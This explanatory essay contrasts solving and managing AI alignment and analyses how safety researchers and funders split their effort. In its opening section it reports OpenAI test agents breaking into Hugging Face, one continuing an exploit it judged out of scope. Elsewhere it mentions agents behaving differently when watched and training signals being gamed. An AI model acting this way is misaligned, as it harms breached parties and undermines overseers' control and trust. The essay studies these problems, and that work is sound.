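# How AI safety priorities change if alignment is managed rather than solved

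## What it means to solve alignment or to manage it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, including when those people cannot check every action. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the concern in 1960, before the field existed, when he wrote that anyone who puts a purpose into a machine had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Researchers concerned about future superhuman systems began using the term "AI alignment" around 2016, and chatbot developers later adopted it for the more everyday task of getting a model to follow instructions.

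In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take actions on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, classed the break-in as a misalignment incident. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, which described the exploit as "outside intended scope" but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

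Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines them by capability, with no threshold for size or training compute, and the boundary of the category moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a model. A regulator or safety team can therefore have more to supervise even in a year when nobody releases a new model.

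People who work on alignment disagree about what sort of problem it is. On the solution view, research can solve it, so priority goes to theory, guarantees (arguments or proofs that a system stays within a stated specification under stated assumptions) and a basic understanding of how models work. On the management view, alignment is a continuing risk that people must keep within bounds for as long as the systems are in use, so priority goes to feedback, repeated checks, capable organisations and oversight. The disagreement affects the portfolio, which is how a funder, company, government or whole field divides its safety money and staff among kinds of work.

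Some of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that go by that name: systems that reliably do the task, systems that do not create or worsen bad social trends, and future systems that do not pursue goals leading to a takeover. These ideals can conflict. A researcher worried about misinformation wants models that make fewer things up, but one worried about takeover may object to that work because it makes models more competent without making their goals safer. So two funders can both report spending on "alignment" while each pays for work the other thinks harmful.

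### The case for managing it

Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, set out the management view at length in November 2026. His argument is structured so that even if one step is wrong, the next still holds.

Großmann begins with the target of alignment. People disagree about values, a single person's values conflict, and behaviour is only partial evidence of what anybody wants. The target also changes. Norms about gender and acceptable speech have changed within living memory, and widely used AI systems may shift the norms by which people later judge them, which he calls performative target shift. Judging by results does not help either, because if every harmful outcome counts as misalignment, the concept is no longer testable. His example is an AI that invents the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2000. The invention was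 fine given what anyone knew then, but if transformers later do severe damage, a judge who looks only at consequences has to call the original system misaligned.

This is probably the weakest part of the case as a guide to spending. Developers routinely set narrow targets, such as the only files an agent may touch, and Großmann accepts that they can. Nobody needs a theory of human values to see that the agents at Hugging Face acted wrongly. The more modest point still holds that somebody has to keep choosing and revising the broader targets. Some philosophers answer that a fair process could settle the principles. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but replies that the difficulty then becomes defining a fair process.

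Großmann next claims that even if the target is fixed, nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system will meet it across open-ended conditions of use. Part of his support comes from results in complexity theory, which he describes as worst-case. The rest concerns methods that developers use now. Training relies on stand-ins for what people want, such as ratings, examples and written principles, and a model can satisfy these without doing what people want. Monitoring becomes less reliable when agents have information that they are being observed. Rare failures also add up at scale. A system that fails once in a million tasks and handles a hundred million tasks a day fails a hundred times a day. That would be a nuisance if the failures were clumsy emails, but a crisis if they were network intrusions.

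His last claim is that aligning each system would still not be enough, because "Alignment does not compose." He cites a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues, who tested models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude, both singly and as organisations of several agents. The organisations met business goals more effectively than the single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Harm can also happen without a group of agents. A small hacking crew that would have given up on an unfamiliar target might succeed with a series of individually permissible answers, such as one explaining the architecture and another interpreting the logs. Großmann concedes that none of the multi-agent studies showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned beforehand. The experiments are therefore good evidence that today's safety training does not carry over to groups,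 but they leave open what would happen with agents that really were aligned.

He therefore wants developers and institutions to monitor effects on society after release and be ready to respond together when, say, AI agents flood a public body with filings. He also wants whoever deploys an agent to stay identifiable and accountable. He argues that money should go now into mitigating harm and making institutions more resilient, since a solution "may never come." He still supports technical alignment research as one form of risk control.

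McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, describe alignment as an iterative process between people and machines that needs regular monitoring during a system's lifetime, a definition Großmann treats as close to his own. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, uses economics to reach a similar conclusion. Chai compares training a model by correcting its outputs to running a city with no property rights or traffic laws, where police have to judge every encounter. Chai would instead split a system into modules that compete for computing resources under rules that put bad behaviour at a disadvantage, and hopes only to make misalignment "costly, detectable, and correctable". The argument relies heavily on the analogy, but it illustrates that managing alignment does not have to mean regulation and can include funding research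 on how to build the systems.

### What a solution would be

The solution view is easy to caricature as a belief in one final breakthrough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the opening essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, gives a much more limited definition. He has in mind superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task. To have solved the problem, people must meet four conditions:

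- Safety: they have avoided a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power that no user or designer intended them to have, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet with humans sidelined or dead.
- Benefits: they have access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, whether or not they choose to use it that way.
- Creation: they have actually built superintelligent agents.
- Elicitation: they can safely get those agents to do their best work on the tasks that matter.

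Failing on Safety means failing outright, but Carlsmith wants people to consider ways to succeed on Safety without a solution. People could avoid the problem by not building such agents, as they are doing now. They could also handle it by building the agents but using them only for restricted tasks, such as mathematical research, or in very confined settings. If either course means giving up the main benefits, he calls the result "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary.

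Under Carlsmith's definition, a solution provides safe superintelligent help with whatever comes next, including the design of the next generation of systems. It need not extend to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build, stay competitive against reckless rivals, or make the AI share human values completely. One developer could solve the problem in this sense while another developer's rogue system is already loose. The solution need not be permanent either, and he thinks that demanding permanence is a way of trying to "grip too hard" on the future.

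Much of Großmann's criticism does not apply to Carlsmith's version of solving alignment. Großmann objects to treating alignment as something people solve once and for all, which Carlsmith does not do. They agree that alignment would not be sufficient, and Carlsmith says his version is very far from enough on its own. They are also worried about different harms. Carlsmith sets aside misuse and cases where people willingly hand power to AI, while Großmann is concerned with feedback loops and overwhelmed institutions, which need no rogue AI. They still disagree about whether to concentrate first on reaching the milestone or on the controls that society would need before and after it.

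The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is closer to the position Großmann describes. It calls for an end to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved." *The Problem*, published by MIRI, explains that developers now get AI systems to work by trial and error. MIRI's researchers think this breaks down with superintelligence, where "the cost of some mistakes is an extinction event". They also think that good behaviour from a system with no real chance of taking over is poor evidence about a system that has one. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. The two views differ most over whether a failure could be so severe that nobody gets to learn from it and try again. Still, MIRI's condition for building superintelligence is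 a scientific consensus that people can do it without destroying themselves, which is a demanding standard but not a guarantee of permanent safety.

### Holding both views

Many practitioners belong to neither camp. Parts of OpenAI's March 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, read like a case for management. OpenAI no longer expects advanced AI to arrive in one jump, so it plans to learn from each system how to make the next one safe, with testing before and after release. It doubts that any single intervention is "the 'solution'" and proposes layers of defence, as in aerospace and nuclear power, so that an accident happens only if every layer fails. But OpenAI also seeks alignment methods that improve as models become more capable, and it names formal verification as something future AI might make practical. It believes that greater machine intelligence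 can help to align superintelligence, but admits that this is "not yet proven".

A company's principles are evidence of what it professes, but they provide little evidence of how it spends. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own safety history and argued that the post tilted it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. The management view generally carries this risk, because "we learn by deploying" can describe a disciplined process, with stopping rules and people empowered to use them, but can also be used to justify releasing models without one.

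Individual researchers mix the views too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) collects several examples. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, likes being able to improve safeguards step by step along with the models, which is a management argument. He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman, and that "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Stuart Russell, a leading AI academic, thinks that aligned AI is possible but that companies won't deliver it without regulation. His position combines the two views, since it makes a solution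 depend on institutions.

### Not solvable in general, or not solvable here

Großmann's title says that alignment is not solvable, but his claim in the text is narrower. He argues that no general guarantee is available across open-ended conditions, though narrow problems may well have solutions, a difference that matters a great deal to funders.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from the same kind of impossibility result but draw nearly the opposite lesson. No program can take an arbitrary AI system and always decide correctly whether its outputs meet a given standard. But engineers only need to build one system that works, and Melo and colleagues show that engineers can assemble an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from parts and operations they have already proved sound. Similarly,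 no tool can tell for every program whether it will ever finish running, but people still prove particular programs correct.

Their simplest construction adds a judge to any model that is certain to finish its computation. The judge is a function that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless stock reply, so the combined system always meets the standard. However, somebody has to write the judge, which brings back Großmann's question about the target, and a system that often gives stock replies is not very useful. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. Developers are now building agents by running models in a loop, and Melo and colleagues point out that the guarantee can lapse in this setup unless the loop has a hard stop.

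So "not in general" does not imply "not for the systems we build." The second claim may still be true of the systems people are building, since frontier developers train a network first and check it afterwards, which Melo and colleagues advise against. Großmann's better evidence is therefore the practical evidence about flawed training signals, evasion of monitors and rare failures at scale. But that evidence concerns current methods, so it is a reason for funding both safeguards today and better methods.

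### Waiting for a solution and working on one

Großmann quotes MIRI's call for a halt as an example of treating alignment as solvable once and for all, and ends by warning that waiting for a solution delays measures society already needs. This conflates waiting for a solution with working on one. MIRI wants the world to wait, but in 2024 it put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one, and it thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers. Leike's team, by contrast, works on alignment while Anthropic continues to release models.

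The warning does apply to a government or company that keeps deploying AI, funds some alignment research and postpones everything else because it expects a solution. Neither MIRI nor Carlsmith recommends this, but it is tempting because it requires little now. Optimism can have a similar effect on research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, as he expects current strategies to be enough. If funders agreed with him and also took "enough" to mean finished, funding would shrink for both alignment research and other safety work.

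Funders therefore have to decide how much to spend on looking for a solution and whether development or release should depend on finding one. They can spend heavily on the search without making either one wait for a solution. The table covers only the first decision and lists the work that would come first under each view.

| Work | View that puts it first | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Solution | Accounts of what goals training produces, and when behaviour in training predicts behaviour in use |
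| Formal guarantees | Solution | Proofs that a system stays within a specification, and designs that make such proofs possible |
| Understanding of models | Solution | Research on how models work inside and how they carry training over to new situations |
| Incident learning | Management | Reports and investigations of events that caused harm or nearly did, and changes made as a result |
| Repeated evaluation | Management | Tests before release and again while people are using the system |
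| Organisational capacity | Management | Staff, authority, information and routines for noticing a warning and acting on it |
| Revisable regulation | Management | Rules with built-in review, and officials able to change them as evidence comes in |

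## Counting where researchers and papers go now

Anyone who wants to move money or staff between the rows of that table should first find out how many people already work on each. No organisation publishes those numbers. Researchers have counted papers and staff for other purposes, but their counts differ so much that a funder who doesn't check the methods could reach very different conclusions depending on which one they use.

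### What a count leaves out

Papers are the easiest thing to count because they are public and anyone can repeat the count. But a count treats a paper that took one student a summer the same as one that took a team two years. It also omits work that never becomes a paper, including most operational work, such as monitoring, incident response and maintaining tests. A paper count therefore understates the work that supporters of the management view would fund, however the papers are classified.

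Counting people captures some of that effort, but it involves guesswork because few organisations publish how many of their staff work on safety, and many people split their time between safety and other work.

Any count also depends on which papers or people belong to the field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. They took their AI ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences, but had to assemble their 1,780 safety papers partly from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers. Their comparison of the two fields suggests that a funder who counts only self-described safety papers will miss a good deal of work on systems already in use. Ethics researchers have long studied harms that AI already causes, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate risks from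 AI capabilities.

How papers are classified probably matters most to these counts. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness in AI safety research, compares its labels with those from an earlier study by Roytburg and Miller for 4,317 papers that both classified. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, only 27% kept that label, while 31% became "reliability" and 32% became general machine learning. The difference comes from definitions rather than mistakes. Roytburg and Miller defined safety broadly to include robustness, verification and all work on explaining models, which the later study put under reliability. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, where 81% of the papers kept their label.

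A smaller choice is whether a paper can have more than one label. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allowed up to three. With one label per paper, the shares add up to 100%, but a paper that uses interpretability to build a monitor must be counted under only one of the two views.

### Papers, and the 4% figure

The paper count most relevant to the two views comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with at least one author at any of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). With help from an OpenAI language model, they picked out 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 and sorted them into eight categories. They also weighted papers by authorship,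 so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Weighting shrinks the sample by about two-fifths.

The reported total of 9,439 papers is the sum of 8,261 generative AI papers and 1,178 safety papers. Safety's share is 12% if the first figure excludes the safety papers, or 14% if it includes them and the total counts them twice. The difference matters little here, but a funder who wants to quote a share should check what the denominator contains.

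Strauss and colleagues found that company research concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before a model's release. They had two language models review the testing papers, and only around 15–35% were judged to deal substantively with what happens after deployment. Research on ethics and bias now comes only from universities. Only four papers in the database address moderation and filtering, the safeguards that developers add around a model once people are using it.

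Their best-known finding is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones address high-stakes deployment problems. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords on eight topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After weighting, only six company papers and 16 academic ones matched the keywords on how AI influences behaviour. None covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots, although families have already sued one chatbot company over these issues.

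The 4% is 67 of 1,527 company papers on generative AI of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so it isn't the share of companies' safety research that goes to deployment. In Strauss and colleagues' breakdown, only about two in five of the papers matching one of the eight topics, from companies and universities together, were safety papers. Dividing those safety papers by the total number of safety papers suggests that very roughly a sixth of safety research touches one of the eight topics. That is still low for the problems that most users run into.

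Keyword counts also include some irrelevant papers and leave out some relevant ones. A paper that tests a model on hospital records counts as medical even if it has no bearing on patients' safety, and a study of people growing dependent on a chatbot is left out if it doesn't use the listed words.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Both explanations are plausible, but companies may also be doing deployment work without publishing the results, and a count of published papers can't distinguish between these explanations.

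### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The technical count was originally 620 active staff, but was corrected to 604 at 67 organisations after a reader noticed that one organisation appeared twice. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year, and at that rate would be around 730 by late 2026.

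The figures are informed guesses based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and research output. Commenters on the post particularly doubted the company figures of 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One noticed that each revision of the count had raised the figures for earlier years and inferred that the current total might be 50–100% too low.

Each organisation also gets a single label. All 40 of Anthropic's people fall under interpretability, the study of how models work inside, although the company has separate teams for alignment, evaluation and safeguards. Taken at face value, the labels put 122 people at interpretability organisations, 100 at three evaluation bodies (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute) and 13 at active organisations devoted to theory or provable safety.

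Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field by research agenda, a loose grouping of people with similar methods and aims. It covers the year to the end of November 2025, so it predates the Hugging Face break-in. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and consider themselves non-specialists in almost all of them. For most agendas they estimate the number of staff, usually as a wide range.

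These estimates do not add up to a head count, because one person can appear under several agendas. The 14 interpretability agendas with estimates sum to between 384 and 934 people, against 122 in the other count. Some of the gap comes from double counting, and some from including university researchers and company staff whom a list of safety organisations leaves out. Averaging the two figures would be a mistake, because they measure different things.

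### Sorting the agendas by the two views

This example places six agendas from the review, three for each view, in the rows of the earlier table. The estimates are Arb Research's, but the placement is a judgement.

| Agenda | What people do | Row in the two-view table | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out a model's internal algorithms, component by component | Understanding of models (solution) | 100–200 |
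| Guaranteed-safe AI | Get AI to produce outputs that provably meet a formal specification | Formal guarantees (solution) | 10–100 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Build formal models of what powerful AI would tend to do, such as seek power | Theory (solution) | 1–10 |
| Capability evaluations | Test whether a model has a particular ability or tendency | Repeated evaluation (management) | 100+ |
| Safeguards | Build classifiers and monitors that block harmful behaviour during use | Repeated evaluation (management) | 100+ |
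| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | Repeated evaluation (management) | 10–100 |

The row for repeated evaluation includes the safeguards and monitoring agendas because both check a model while people are using it. It also includes capability evaluations, which makes its count generous, since most capability testing happens before release.

Counting each range at its midpoint and "100+" as 100 gives about 210 people in the solution agendas and 255 in the management agendas, so the solution share is 45%. The share falls to 27% if every solution estimate is at the bottom of its range and every management estimate is at the top, and rises to 60% in the reverse case. It could be below 27%, because the open-ended figures have no upper limit.

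The table shows a field divided fairly evenly, but it omits the largest agenda in the review. Arb Research calls this agenda iterative alignment, meaning the repeated adjustment of a model by training on its outputs, and estimates that more than 500 people do it "in some sense", mostly in the teams that refine models at the big companies. A developer who keeps correcting a model after seeing how it behaves is managing alignment, but the developer also hopes to end up with a model that needs less correcting, which sounds more like solving it. Counting those 500 people as working on management lowers the solution share to 22%, while counting them as working on a solution raises it to 74%. The data don't show which count is right, so iterative alignment should be reported separately, and a headline share shouldn't be trusted unless it states how iterative alignment was counted.

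Scope has a similar effect. Three of the four management rows (incident learning, organisational capacity and revisable regulation) have no staff in this exercise because Arb Research covered only technical work, leaving out policy, misuse, resilience and standards (see its *Methodology* page). The 500 non-technical staff in the head count would fill some of that gap. Adding all of them to the management side would again lower the solution share to about 22%, but that would overcorrect, because the 500 include campaigners for a pause in AI development, whose position is closer to MIRI's.

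### Allowing for work that companies do not publish

Arb Research used only public information, and warns that its estimates are off by some unknown factor as a result. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists commercial advantage, national security and the tedium of writing a paper as reasons companies keep safety research to themselves. Strauss and colleagues saw some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But they excluded system cards, the long documents that companies release alongside new models, and Arb Research reports that OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work there. The number of papers can therefore fall while effort is rising.

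Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, assigning each to the category that fit it best. Of these, 39% were on improving human feedback, 24% on interpretability, 13% on robustness and 11% on safety evaluations. Only 3% were on safety by design, which includes formal proofs. They found no papers on AI control, which means making models less dangerous even if they are misaligned, or on the safety of interactions between AI systems.

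They then asked, for each category, whether a company would have reason to do the research whether or not it published the results, because the work improves its reputation, helps it comply with regulation or makes its products more useful. If there are few papers but the incentives are strong, companies may well be doing the work privately. If the incentives are weak too, companies are probably neglecting it. They expected incentives to stay weak for safety by design, multi-agent safety and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them.

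Delaney and colleagues seem to have been right to leave control off their list of likely gaps, even though it had no papers at the time. A year later, Arb Research listed 22 outputs on it, involving all three companies. Delaney and colleagues' pessimism about model organisms looks less sound, because Arb Research also lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. OpenAI contributed to that work.

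The size of the hidden workforce is harder to estimate. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough count of company safety staff (Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives her figures as about 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. She estimated about 200 at OpenAI alone, compared with 15 in the 2025 head count. Some of that difference is growth, but most must come from differing definitions, since her tally doesn't define a safety role and may include content moderation and policy staff.

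The head count includes 85 people at the three companies it covers. The other 288 people in Olson's tally may do work that the six agendas miss. If they do, and all of them work on evaluation, safeguards and monitoring, the solution share drops from 45% to 28%. If they instead divide in the same proportion as the companies' published papers, 21 on interpretability and safety by design and nine on evaluations, the share rises to 55%.

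The lower figure is the better guide. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some research on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to succeed. Safeguards also make a product easier to sell and help its maker avoid bad publicity. Companies therefore have the most reason to do the work that the management view puts first, but the least reason to publish it. Some of the 288 are surely in Arb Research's estimates already, which would make the true shift smaller. A share in the thirties is a fair guess, but it isn't precise enough to base a budget on an exact percentage.

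Small numbers are more reliable than shares. Very few people work on theory by any count. There are 13 in the head count, and between 14 and 73 across the eight theory agendas for which Arb Research gives estimates. Companies have little commercial reason to be doing much more theory in secret.

Deployment research is the opposite case, because the companies hold the logs, incident reports and usage data it requires. A funder who responds to the shortage of papers with research grants may be paying people who cannot get the data. Strauss and colleagues recommend tiered access, with limited samples for vetted academics, more for accredited auditors under confidentiality agreements, and power for regulators to compel disclosure. A government could also ask the companies how many people they employ on each kind of safety work, which would show how they divide their effort better than another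 count of their papers.

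## Classifying what funders pay for

Outside funders leave a clearer record than companies do. Published grants have an amount, a date and a recipient, so anyone can use them to work out which kinds of safety work a funder pays for, whatever its stated philosophy.

A reader can classify a funder's spending by listing its grants from the last one or two years and placing each in a row of the two-view table. The grants should be sorted by what the money buys rather than by what the recipient believes, since a group convinced that alignment is solvable may spend its grant on lobbying. Training programmes and public communication serve both views, so they go in a separate group, as does biosecurity.

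An analyst can handle mixed grants with the method in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside analysis that separates AI grants from biosecurity grants. It calculates a minimum and a maximum for each cause and takes the average. Here, the analyst can split each mixed grant evenly between the categories, then recalculate the totals with the whole grant in one category and again with it in the other. It helps to calculate the shares by both money and number of grants, because one huge grant can dominate the first and many small ones the second. Comparisons of yearly spending also require dividing each multi-year grant by its length.

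### One funder, grant by grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 recommendations worth $34.33 million. Nearly all are for "general support", so classifying them depends on knowing what each organisation mainly does. The amounts below are the fund's, and the classifications are judgements.

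| Kind of work | Grants | $ million | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory (solution) | 8 | 1.80 | Eisenstat Research Program, John Wentworth, David Lorell, James Payor, CORAL, Live Theory, Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) |
| Formal guarantees (solution) | 1 | 0.22 | Topos Institute |
| Understanding of models (solution) | 1 | 0.28 | Timaeus |
| Incident learning (management) | 0 | 0 | None |
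| Repeated evaluation (management) | 2 | 1.68 | Palisade Research, METR |
| Organisational capacity (management) | 2 | 0.62 | AI Lab Watch, OAISIS |
| Revisable regulation (management), including all AI policy groups | 23 | 11.09 | AI Policy Institute, RAND, Foundation for American Innovation and 20 others |
| Technical work that could serve either view | 8 | 3.61 | PIBBSS, FAR.AI, ACS Research, Flourishing Future Foundation, Center for AI Safety, Center on Long-Term Risk, ALTER, a University of Toronto group |
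| Public communication and forecasting | 7 | 6.41 | AI Futures Project, MIRI, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Metaculus, CivAI, Center for Humane Technology, Sage Future |
| Training and shared infrastructure | 9 | 2.56 | Lightcone Infrastructure, Singapore AI Safety Hub, MATS and six others |
| Biosecurity, other causes and work that fits no row | 27 | 6.07 | SecureDNA, SecureBio, Ovelle Bio and 24 others |

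The three solution rows total $2.29 million and the four management rows total $13.39 million. If the $3.61 million of ambiguous technical work is split evenly, the solution share is 21% of the combined total of these three amounts. It falls to 12% if all the ambiguous money is counted as management and rises to 31% if all of it is counted as solution. The solution share is higher by number of grants, at 31% with a range of 22–40%, because the theorists' grants are mostly small.

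That range leaves out the most important judgement, which is how to treat the 23 policy groups. Few of these groups work only on revisable rules, and some campaign for particular laws. Excluding them raises the solution share from 21% to 50%. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field, lists Tallinn's own priorities, which include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Somebody who wants the world to wait for a solution could favour all of these, so 21% probably understates how much the fund cares about solving alignment. It is still a generous estimate of how much the fund spends on attempts to solve it, because it includes half of the ambiguous money.

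MIRI poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. It holds a strict version of the solution view but now puts policy and communications first, so its $1.61 million is counted as public communication. Counting that money as theory would raise the solution share from 21% to 27%.

The policy money fits Tallinn's stated wish to restrict AI. His priorities also include constructive work, such as safety specifications and controls built into hardware, but that work is much harder to find in the list.

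The list reflects more than Tallinn's views, because twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, scored the applications in three tracks. PIBBSS, which trains researchers from other disciplines and supports their work, got $1,002,000 from the three evaluators in one track and $12,000 from the six in the main track. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method rather than disagreement, because evaluators score the value of each further dollar, which falls once somebody else has funded the group. Still, different evaluators would probably have produced a different list.

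About $9.7 million of the recommended total, or 28%, consists of pledges to match other people's donations, including $1.39 million of the $1.61 million recommended for MIRI. If those donations don't come in, the final shares will differ from the ones above.

### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is much bigger. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

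Other figures for the same funder differ because they cover different things. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its 2025 giving on AI safety at $400 million, a best guess based on public grants. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the part of that giving made by the funder's technical safety team at more than $150 million. The funder's grants database doesn't show how the money divides between the two views either. For example, Open Philanthropy filed a $1.6 million grant to the London Initiative for Safe AI under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which identifies the department that paid but reveals little about the research.

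Coefficient Giving's own account of its recent growth names four AI grants:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving
- more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control
- $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress
- $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety

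Resolution and Tsimerman's institute belong mainly under theory, while Redwood's control work belongs on the management side. Excluding Epoch, which serves both views, 71% of the remaining $240 million goes to the solution side. However, $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on its hiring progress and computing needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. If only the $108 million base is counted, the solution side's share is 63%.

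The funder chose to highlight these four grants, so they are weak evidence about the other several hundred million dollars. They are still strong evidence about theory, which has only a few dozen people by the staff counts in the previous section. Resolution's grant is more than four times the total SFF recommended in 2025, and it would change the theory row even if every other grant this year went to management.

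The money will add fewer researchers than the sum suggests, at least at first. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* lists a founding team drawn from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist. Some of the money therefore pays people who were already doing this work, though it also gives them much more computing power than a small nonprofit could afford.

### Reasons on paper and applications in hand

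Coefficient Giving's public reasoning seems much closer to the management view than those four grants do. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in September 2026, compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have incident investigators, disease surveillance and independent auditors. The call is for people to build the equivalents for AI.

The mismatch is mostly due to who applies. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, written by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker in late 2025, lists work that no significant project was pushing forward, including better tracking and reporting of incidents and tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in the wild. The grantmaker attributes these gaps to a lack of promising applications for most of the work funders would like to support. Resolution, by contrast, had a well-known team ready and went from first conversation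 to confirmed grant in six weeks.

Grantmakers also influence which proposals they receive. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) says he spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving bringing in better proposals. One researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave the researcher and a colleague $1 million to try something ambitious in formal software verification, and they later founded a company. In the table, that grant would count towards formal guarantees, although the original request was for a single experiment.

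Another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, commenting on Mendel's post, thought the funder would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and interpretability without him, because the commenter knew those areas much less well. A low share of funding can therefore mean that a funder lacks staff who can judge the work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* makes the same point about total funding. It estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would move more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise go unspent.

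Eligibility rules have a blunter effect because they can exclude whole topics. Project Tailwind offers funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million, but according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it automatically filters out proposals that aren't directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. A proposal to study how people become dependent on chatbots would probably fail at that stage. Its absence from the grants list would then reflect the funder's purpose and would not show whether anyone wanted to do the research.

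### Public money in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one grant programme on each side of this classification. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of its Alignment Project, which drew more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects in February 2026. The total available was £27 million, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

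AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. Both projects fit the solution side. The third is harder to place because it combines theory and management. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how a system's behaviour adapts to its users, and also what rules and institutions should surround deployed AI, so an even split is reasonable.

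AISI's other programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, pays for research on what happens when AI becomes part of systems such as health care and energy grids. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each. If the whole Alignment Project counts as solution work and all the systemic grants count as management work, solution work gets 87% of the two programmes' combined money and 75% of their grants.

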